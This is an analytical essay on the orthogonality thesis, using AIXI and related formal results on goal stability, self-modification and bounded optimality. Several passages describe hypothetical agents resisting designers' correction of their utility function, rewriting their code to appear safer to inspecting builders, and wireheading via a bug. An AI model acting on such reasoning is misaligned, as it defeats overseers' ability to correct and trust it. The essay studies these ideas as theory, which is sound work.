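Some philosophers think intelligence or rationality includes judging one's own ends. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain and pleasure in the normal way, except that he never cares about what happens to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, even though the man might plan flawlessly.

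AIXI's formula can define a similar agent. If each step lasts a day, a designer can set the discount weight of every seventh step to zero. The agent then ignores rewards on Tuesdays but predicts and plans as well as before. Parfit's man is harder to represent because his preferences change every week, when Tuesday arrives and he starts to care about it.

Yudkowsky replies to such accounts that a definition of intelligence can't make an agent less powerful. If a paperclip maximiser can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, it hardly matters whether we call it intelligent.

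This reply makes it nearly true by definition that intelligence can serve any goal, because it takes "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving whatever goal one has. But it is still a factual question whether an agent that can't judge its goals would predict or plan any worse. It might misjudge people, for example, because people constantly act on their views about what is worthwhile. AIXI settles this for the ideal case. Its mixture includes programs that model people and their moral arguments, so it can learn to predict what a philosopher will say about counting sand without having to decide whether the philosopher is right.

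### Can moral knowledge change what an agent wants?

Dung says in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge limit which final goals a system has. The essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends this view. It argues that if moral realism is true, a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would then pursue pleasure if it were rational. The essay gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50 per cent.

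In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) explains that this argument works only if objective moral truths exist, every sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but doesn't rule it out.

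The last condition is a form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. Yudkowsky notes that most modern internalists seem to hold the weaker view that when people call an act right, they partly mean that it motivates them. A paperclip maximiser that never calls anything right is consistent with this weaker view.

AIXI-like agents conflict with the stronger view. Suppose an agent of Mennen's type can make 10 paperclips with action A or 5 with action B, and assigns probability *p* to A being morally wrong. A makes 10 paperclips whether or not it is wrong, so its expected value is 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10. The agent chooses A even if it is certain that A is wrong.

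An internalist can answer that the agent doesn't understand that A is wrong, because understanding this includes being moved by it. This position is consistent, but the missing understanding doesn't make the agent any worse at prediction or planning. Bostrom allows that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, an agent might have perfect instrumental rationality and lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. The internalist then can't infer that a highly capable agent would behave morally.

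AIXI also helps with a weakness in the usual defence of the thesis. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal. He later conceded that this is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have such a stable final goal, which the Tall Order would rule out. Definable agents don't require this assumption, because the goal is part of the formula and a theorem guarantees that an optimal policy exists. The Tall Order is therefore false of definable agents in general, but it could still be true of a narrower class, such as minds that can rewrite their own goals.

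### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) criticise an argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. The first concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals. They mention AIXI as an example of instrumental intelligence, since its framework doesn't allow the reward function to be revised.

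Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go program. People who warn about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that a program that can think beyond the game like this should also be able to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to suppose that it could have the first kind of thought but not the second. People can have both, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up.

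Häggström replies that the program could consider any of these thoughts, but that intelligence also involves rejecting false ones. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so if killing everyone left the number of wins unchanged, it would reject the claim that doing so has negative utility. It could accept that killing everyone would reduce the world's total pleasure, and still not care.

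AIXI suggests a non-arbitrary place to draw the line. Its hypotheses cover every computable environment, so it isn't confined to the board and can learn whether bribery brings reward. But it uses such facts only to predict the results of its actions. It can consider whether bribery would win the game, but not whether winning is worthwhile, unless the answer affects future rewards. An agent can therefore have an extremely broad view of the world without being able to revise its goal.

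Müller and Cannon could respond that AIXI isn't generally intelligent because, unlike people, it can't change its goals. This objection depends partly on how general intelligence is defined, but it does identify a real gap, because AIXI can't show what a mind that could change its goals would do.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. It concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" and that stories about paperclip maximisers are highly unrealistic. AIXI didn't evolve, so this generalisation doesn't cover it, but its goal does affect what it learns. For example, the reward seeker and the knowledge seeker in the maze experiments learned different things, but both goals were possible.

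### Would a self-modifying agent keep its goal?

AIXI's actions affect only its environment, so its goal never changes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the simple formulas therefore do not rule out that every agent able to reflect on and rewrite itself must end up with one particular utility function, and that such agents have a great advantage over the rest.

The usual reply is that an agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he refuses it. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that nearly all advanced AI systems would protect their goals for this reason.

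Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) tested this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function that its next self will have. Everitt and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how the agent evaluates the future. What they call a "realistic" agent uses

$$Q(ha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{\text{now}}(hae) + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}(hae)\,\right],$$

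where u_now is its present utility function, which also determines V, and π_next is the policy that its modified self would follow. A "hedonistic" agent instead scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but wrongly assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.

One of their examples is a chess program that can exploit a bug to give itself a utility of 1 whatever happens. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.6 per step while it tries to win, and that after exploiting the bug it would move at random, which is worth 0.1 per step by its original utility function. The discount factor is 0.9, and its move on the present step is equally good either way.

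| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might change its goal by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, because if it changed it, it would get 0.6 for the present move but only 0.1 per step afterwards.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is equally good by its original utility function in the situations that actually arise. An optimal agent would not adopt a worse policy, because doing so would lower its expected utility. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The proof works for any discounted sum of bounded utilities, so it applies equally to benevolent goals and to making paperclips.

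The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it doesn't rule out that the agent will tamper with its percepts. It also concerns the realistic agent, which isn't AIXI. Everitt and colleagues note that when designers assume that an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself, they typically produce an ignorant agent. AIXI's formula makes that assumption, so a machine that followed the formula would have no reason to protect its goal.

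The result does show that some definable agents could change their goals but don't. If its designers specified the wrong utility function, such an agent also tries to stop them from correcting the function.

Yudkowsky points to other designs, developed by early 2017, for agents that can reason about themselves and keep their preferences. These designs also accept any utility function, but their computing time is roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they consider. The same might not hold for agents with less computing power. According to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals can be stable under reflection in powerful but limited systems, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them.

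### When an agent gains by changing its goal

An agent that judges changes by its present goal may still decide to change that goal. The following example is based on one in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020). A paperclip maximiser's builders fear it and can inspect its code. If it keeps its goal, there is a 10 per cent chance that they will leave it running, in which case it will make 1,000 paperclips. If it rewrites itself to care as much about human welfare as about paperclips, the chance rises to 90 per cent, but it will make only 500 if left running. The expected numbers are 100 and 450, so the change is better by the standard of the original goal.

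The agent can't get the same result by keeping its goal and acting kindly, because the builders respond to the goal they find in its code. Miller and colleagues think that such a change will usually make sense only if the agent cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its utility function. This is consistent with Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that percepts don't depend on the agent's modifications.

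A series of such changes can take an agent far from its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each giving half its weight to the other's goal. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt its values. The extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip under their new, shared goal, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser made each change willingly, and now wants to eliminate paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change conditional on never accepting a later one that was worse for paperclips.

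Miller and colleagues suggest that when many AI systems compete for survival, the survivors might converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing the others. They stress that this might not happen, since the best goal for one agent may depend on the goals of the rest.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Because of these cases, Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the thesis, which differ from Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms. In their weak version, more or less every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in some environment, and in their strong version, in every environment. AIXI supports the weak version for definable agents and for the goals that its formulas can express, if intelligence means skill at prediction and planning. It can't establish the strong version, because the environment in AIXI's definition can react only to the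 agent's actions, not to its goal.

Neither version concerns which goals are likely. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that people argue that an AI with alien goals is theoretically possible and then treat hostile AI as probable. Little follows from possibility alone, as one of Yudkowsky's own arguments shows. If a million bits describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that at least one of them has a given property has that many chances to be true. This is as good a reason to expect that some possible mind is benevolent as that one is a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong notes that the AI systems people actually build will come from particular teams, using particular methods and probably aiming for a narrow range of goals.

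*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, states that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". AIXI supports a weaker claim, that beneficial goals need not emerge from intelligence alone. It doesn't show how often a particular training method would produce them.

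## What can an uncomputable optimum show about agents that can be built?

People who cite AIXI in debates about AI usually care about machines that somebody could build. Nobody could build AIXI, so they need a further argument to draw conclusions about physical agents from its definition. One such argument is based on the history of computer chess. In another, they ask why some goals should work in practice and others not. In a third, they imagine an AIXI-like being that designs the agent.

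### What an unfinishable search proved about chess

In the 1830s, American audiences watched the Mechanical Turk, a figure that appeared to play chess by clockwork. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside, but he also thought that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess opponent may reply with any legal move. In the passage that History of Information reprints, Poe says the matter can be settled by "a mathematical demonstration, a priori".

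Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) points out that chess involves no chance once the players have chosen colours, and that both players know every earlier move. A machine can therefore follow every legal continuation, including every possible reply by the opponent, to the end of the game and work backwards to the best move.

No computer could finish that search. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side can go roughly 1,000 ways, and 40 moves by each side give 1,000^40, or 10^120, games. According to The Spectator's *It's a knockout*, Shannon estimated that there were at least that many. At one operation per game, the search would take as many operations as Lloyd thinks the universe has had time to perform. The search still refutes Poe, because his argument was about what any number of gears could do.

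AI alignment researchers call this method unbounded analysis. They first ask how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, because they think someone who can't answer even that question hasn't understood the problem. But unlimited computing power can remove the difficult part. For example, an agent that could simulate its successor exactly would easily decide whether to trust it, but the agent would have to be larger than the successor. This solution doesn't help an agent that wants to build something smarter than itself.

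No one could have worked out from Shannon's exhaustive search that it would be 47 years before a computer beat the world chess champion, rather than five or five thousand. Shannon also sketched practical methods, such as searching a smaller tree and scoring the positions at its edge by counting pieces. Later programmers added ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice.

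Only some of these methods still work if the goal changes. Suppose both players want to lose. Exhaustive search still works once the values of winning and losing are swapped. Alpha-beta pruning can still cut a search four moves deep, with 30 moves per position, from 810,000 final positions to as few as 1,799. But "more pieces are better" is a rule of thumb for winning. A practical program that plays to lose needs a different rule, and its programmers may not find one as good. Exhaustive search uses no such rules, so the fact that it works for a goal can't show whether a good rule exists for that goal.

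An impractical design is enough to answer an inevitablist who thinks that reasoning as such cannot serve an arbitrary goal, just as it would be enough to answer Poe, who argued that no machine could play chess. AIXI is uncomputable, but computable variants such as AIXItl can take its place. An inevitablist who makes a claim only about machines of feasible size is more like someone who doubted in 1950 that a computer would ever beat a grandmaster, a doubt that it took actual chess programs to refute.

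### No known reason for a difference

Yudkowsky's argument from parity is that nobody knows a reason why feasible agents should exist for some goals but not others. The designs described earlier for agents that can reason about themselves take doubly exponential time. If a problem of size 5 took 2^32 steps, or about 4 billion, one of size 10 would take 2^1,024, or about 10^308. According to Yudkowsky, someone who thinks that every AI will come to value sapient life must hold that programmers can make such designs efficient for finding policies that protect sapient life, but never for finding policies that make the most paperclips. They may also have to revise their position each time somebody invents a faster design.

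The argument doesn't require all goals to be equally hard. Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal was to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero. SHA-512 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into a hash of 512 random-looking bits. Someone who makes paperclips can tell that a method is better because it produces more paperclips, but a hash that is almost zero gives no clue about how to reach zero.

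In a smaller version of the example, one agent earns 1 for printing a thousand ones, and another earns 1 for printing any 1,000-bit string whose SHA-512 hash is zero. If the hash behaves like a random function, about 2^488 of the 2^1,000 possible strings qualify. A planner that knows the rules and, like AIXI, has unlimited computing power can try every string, so it earns 1 with either goal. Even if a physical computer made 10^120 random attempts, it would have about one chance in 10^34 of finding a suitable string.

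Two goals that are equally easy for an ideal planner can differ enormously in difficulty for a real one. Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis is compatible with this, because it is only the claim that agents are as tractable as their goals. The case that a paperclip maximiser could be built therefore depends on what we know about wire and factories. AIXI adds nothing to that case, because its definition ignores how much computation is needed.

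Parity could also fail if some goals were harder than others for an agent to keep, a possibility Christiano raised. A powerful system may retrain parts of itself, and perhaps it can supervise that retraining adequately only if its goal is a direct function of its sense data. In that case, it would be possible to build powerful agents with goals about their own inputs, but perhaps not ones with goals about the world. Christiano doesn't consider this the most likely outcome, and it would give inevitablists little support, because caring about other people is a goal about the world.

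### A designer without limits

Armstrong admits that AIXI is impossible in practice and tries to get from it to a physical agent in one step. He imagines an AIXI-like being with some goal G and all its impossible resources, whose task is to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. The being is so intelligent that it produces the most effective physical agent for G. Armstrong argues that if the being can succeed in the thought experiment, the agent it designs can exist, even though the being itself can't.

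The conclusion follows, but "can succeed" already assumes that some physical agent is good at G. Suppose the best agent possible in our universe achieves only 3 per cent of what the designer could achieve with its own resources. Even a perfect designer could not build a better one, because unlimited intelligence helps it choose among the possible agents but doesn't make any others possible. Someone who denies that an efficient paperclip maximiser can exist expects the designer to fail for this reason.

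An agent can also achieve G without wanting it. A designer that wants paperclips might find it most effective to build an agent that loves people and makes paperclips in exchange for those people's safety. Under Armstrong's working definition, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, whether or not it wants them. So an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals. This definition suits Bostrom's purpose of predicting what an agent would do. But under it, an inevitablist can accept the designer's agent and still say that no mind could want paperclips for their own sake.

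Armstrong lists what someone must accept in order to deny the thesis for a goal G. The first item is that no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist. The others include:

- A highly motivated human society with vast resources and a million years to spend could not design such an algorithm.
- A society that was highly motivated to achieve G itself could not do so.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient intelligence to follow G.
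- No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

Armstrong points out that the later claims all follow from the first. They therefore add no support to the designer argument, but they do suggest where to look for evidence. Armstrong thinks the claim about a society motivated to achieve G contradicts everything we know about human nature.

Human goals, which have ranged from those of religious saints to those of serial killers, are evidence too. Armstrong argues that if even one person has ever had a certain goal, however strange, we could build an AI with that goal, at least if we could digitally copy that person's mind. This argument starts from minds that physically exist, so it is better evidence about feasible agents than AIXI is, although it covers only human goals and whatever variations on them a programmer could introduce. Armstrong accepts that the paper's results don't prove the thesis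 for agents we could build, but thinks they make it more likely.

Armstrong's restriction to goals that are not too complex also matters more for agents that can be built. A physical agent has no room to store a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, while AIXI-like definitions have no such limit.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), put the limits of the machine into the definition of the ideal. Instead of asking for the best action, they ask for the best program that a particular machine can run:

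$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here M is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the finite set of programs it can run, and V is the expected utility of running program l on M in the possible environments **E**. They call such an agent bounded-optimal.

The definition accounts for the time spent thinking. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but in a tournament it would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian therefore distinguish computable rules, which some program eventually carries out, from the much smaller set of feasible rules, which some program carries out in time on the given machine.

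A bounded-optimal program exists for almost any goal. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits, or about 67 million, so it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a finite number with about 20 million digits. If every program has a definite, finite expected utility, at least one has the highest. The proof doesn't require a universal prior or a continuous utility function.

A goal that has no optimal agent when memory is unlimited can have one when memory is limited. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent that first acts at step t receives 1 − 1/t, so waiting longer is always better unless it waits forever. Suppose the agent's program makes no random choices, has only 1,024 internal states, and receives the same percept at every step while it waits. If it hasn't acted by step 1,024, it must repeat a state, and it then cycles through the same states without ever acting. The best such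 agent therefore acts at step 1,024 and receives about 0.999.

Agents of this kind therefore trivially exist, and the open question is how well the best one does. In one version of the hash task, for example, any string with a hash of zero will do, so a tiny program that stores such a string earns the full reward, although nobody knows how to write that program. In another version, the environment sends a new random string of 1,000 bits each time, and the agent must add 1,000 bits that give the combined string a hash of zero. A stored answer is almost useless there. The table assumes that SHA-512 has no exploitable weakness.

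| Task | Planner with unlimited computing | Best program for a real computer | Best program anyone can write today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a thousand ones | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Print any string with a hash of zero | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Complete a new string so that its hash is zero | Succeeds | Almost always fails | Almost always fails |

An optimal agent for a real computer exists in every row, but in the last row it is hardly better than a program that does nothing. To show that a capable physical agent for making paperclips exists, one has to show that making paperclips is unlike the case in the last row. To show that such an agent can be built, one also has to show that making paperclips is unlike the case in the middle row.

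The best program also depends on the machine. Suppose a machine sorts letters and the next letter arrives at a random time within the next ten seconds. A careful rule takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7 if it finishes before the next letter arrives, and a quick rule takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5. The careful rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.21, and the quick rule's is 0.25. If the machine ran twice as fast, the careful rule would be better, with an expected value of 0.455 against 0.375 for the quick rule. Russell and Subramanian simulated a similar machine and found that a well-chosen sequence of rules could beat the best single rule by about 7 per cent with no extra computing power.

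The best sorter for a small machine need not represent its goal. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's standard for judging the agent, and they note that some agents may contain a copy of it but none has to. AIXI-like designs keep the goal separate from prediction and planning, so a designer can replace it. The sorter might instead be a list of rules that mix accuracy, speed and the layout of the bins, and a designer who wanted it to do something else might have to start again. There could then be a capable program for each of two goals, but no single program that can pursue whichever of the two it is given.

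Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. Roughly, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if a machine faster by some constant factor lets it do at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine, once the environment is complex enough. They found programs that meet this standard whatever the time pressure, by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one after another, on a machine about four times as fast. But only the deadline varies in this result, while the preferences between actions stay the same. A comparable result for changes of goal would come much closer to supporting the orthogonality thesis.

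AIXItl can work with many different rewards, but it needs astronomically more computing than the programs it is compared with. Russell and Subramanian would accept an asymptotically bounded-optimal program for an interesting task unless it needed an enormously faster machine to match the best program. They also suspect, but have not proved, that simple designs that eventually make the right choice are poor starting points for finding programs that do well on a real machine. If they are right, AIXI may be a poor guide to the best feasible agents even though it ranks above all of them.

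### Why "nearly optimal" may not help

The theorems about AIXI don't support the idea that a physical agent could come close to it, because a program that approximates AIXI and has to stop at some point gives no bound on its error. There are also simple environments in which every feasible program probably falls far short of AIXI.

Suppose the agent must predict bits produced by a good cipher with a secret 128-bit key. A short program describes the cipher, and the key adds only 128 bits to its length, so AIXI would soon predict almost perfectly. Not knowing the key adds at most about 45 to AIXI's total expected squared error, by the bound given earlier. A computer that tested 10^18 keys a second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. If the cipher is secure, no feasible program does noticeably better than chance, and even the best one's squared error grows by about 1/4 with every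 bit.

Planning can be just as hard for an agent that knows its environment completely, as the agent in the last row of the table does. Perfect play earns a reward of 1, so a program with an expected reward of 0.5 would have to break the hash function half the time.

General methods of planning are also slow. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) notes that computing the value of an optimal policy takes time exponential in the horizon, even if the agent can look up the probability of any percept instantly. With two actions and two percepts, each step has four possible outcomes, so a plan for the 459 steps that matter at a discount factor of 0.99 would have to cover about 10^276 histories.

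Their main results concern learning, where unlimited computing power doesn't help either. Their agent knows that its environment is one of N candidates. If the remaining candidates disagree strongly about the value of some policy, the agent follows that policy for a while and records how far each candidate's predictions are from the rewards it receives. It drops a candidate when the total error grows too large. The number of steps on which the agent is not nearly optimal grows roughly in proportion to N, and for some sets of candidates no agent can do much better. For the set of all computable environments, no agent has a finite limit on this number that holds in every environment.

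A lock with a 30-bit code has about a billion possible codes, and each wrong attempt rules out only one, so any agent, including AIXI, would need about 537 million attempts on average. An agent that does well within a lifetime must therefore start with useful knowledge or live in a world that offers better clues than the lock does.

Genewein and colleagues point out that many limits from complexity theory describe the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computing than those limits suggest. They also say that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in almost every serious problem, including chess, and that progress comes from better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and shortcuts. So the worst cases rule out a feasible agent that comes close to AIXI in every environment, but they don't rule out one that is extremely good at making paperclips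 on Earth.

### Smaller than the world

A physical agent is part of the world it has to understand. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) build this into their model in *The World Is Bigger!*. Their environment is unbounded and computes the agent, so it has more capacity than any agent inside it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, designers can usually enlarge the agent until it has more capacity than its environment, and in Hutter's theory both are unbounded.

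Their example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours, but these rules are enough to run any program. An agent is a finite group of cells. Some receive input, some produce output and the rest store its internal state. Under certain conditions, the rest of the grid acts like an ordinary environment that the agent can only partly observe.

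Lewandowski and colleagues proved that the size of an agent's internal state limits its capacity, so there is always some behaviour it cannot produce. An agent with 1,024 states, for example, cannot wait for 5,000 identical percepts and then act. AIXI remembers its entire history and keeps every hypothesis that fits it, but a small agent has to forget things. If it keeps encountering something new, it may do better to keep adjusting a rough model than to look for a final one.

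They also propose a goal for which an agent should never stop learning. They call it interactivity, and define it as

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}),$$

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and the second term allows the program to use the agent's past. If an agent's next moves take 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 100 bits given its past, its interactivity is 900. Both simple behaviour and unpredictable behaviour score low. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent that maximises a practical version of this measure, based on prediction errors, does worse than it could if it ever stops learning.

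That theorem concerns interactivity, and other goals can be much less demanding. An agent that only wants a certain button pressed can stop learning once it knows how to press it. The goal therefore partly determines how much capacity is useful to an agent of limited size. An agent smaller than the world can't know it perfectly, whatever the goal, but people have the same limit and still pursue a great variety of goals.

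### AIXI as an upper bound

Researchers now use AIXI more as an upper limit on how good any agent could be than as a model for building agents. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything, and they describe two ways to think about it. One is to extrapolate from present systems, though superintelligence may be very different from them. The other is to start from the theoretical limit and work down. They put AIXI at the far end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence.

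An upper limit on performance can be useful even if nothing reaches it. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI's theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern combustion engine. Thermodynamics implies that an engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, but this limit is not evidence that any engine reaches 40 per cent. Similarly, AIXI's value for paperclips is an upper limit on the average performance of any paperclip maker, under a given prior. It doesn't show how close the best feasible one comes.

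AIXI is a method of learning, so it has to be compared with a network's design and training method together. Comparing it with a trained language model would require giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a more specialised method may do better on a particular set of tests. Genewein and colleagues argue that AIXI is certain to overtake that method eventually as the range of tasks broadens.

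They also see a connection between AIXI and the training of language models. Training penalises a model for each word according to the probability the model gave that word. A word given a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits to the penalty, and a word given 1/2 adds 1 bit. A model with lower penalties could compress the text into fewer bits. Training on a huge variety of text can therefore count as a limited approximation of AIXI's universal prediction, one that improves with scale. AIXI's design would then suggest adding explicit planning to the trained model.

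Genewein and colleagues think this gives some reason to expect that present methods could achieve a lot, but they say such arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. The comparison is also mainly with AIXI's predictor. A model that predicts text well could help with many goals, but how well it predicts doesn't determine which goal, if any, the finished system pursues.

### Do trained systems search for the best action?

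Companies also train models with rewards, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely in future. These models run on physical computers, and some are very capable. Genewein and colleagues mention a project in which AI translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in less than two weeks. Such capability does not by itself show that a model has learned to do what AIXI does, which is to predict the results of its actions and choose the one with the highest expected reward.

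An agent can get good results without calculating expected values. Two commuters, for example, might both cycle to work every day. One works out each morning that the bus is worth 6 points on average and the bicycle 6.5, and the other cycles from habit. They earn the same reward while conditions stay the same. If both read that roadworks have reduced the value of cycling to 5, the first takes the bus that morning, while the second keeps cycling until enough bad journeys have changed the habit. Training with rewards could have produced an agent like either commuter.

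Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far models trained with rewards have learned to make decisions implicitly, and how far the software that companies build around models supplies the planning that AIXI's design requires. They list robust planning among the weaknesses of current systems. However, a lack of explicit search would not settle how close a system is to AIXI, because Self-AIXI and AIQI choose actions without searching through future plans and are still guaranteed to perform well under certain conditions.

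A system that earns a high reward at some task proves that a feasible program can be good at that task, whatever mechanism it uses. AIXI could never prove this. But the mechanism affects whether the goal is a separate part of the system. If a system predicts consequences and then scores them, someone could in principle change the scoring and keep the rest. If training has turned the reward into thousands of habits, the goal may not be stored in any single place, and giving the system a new one would mean training it again.
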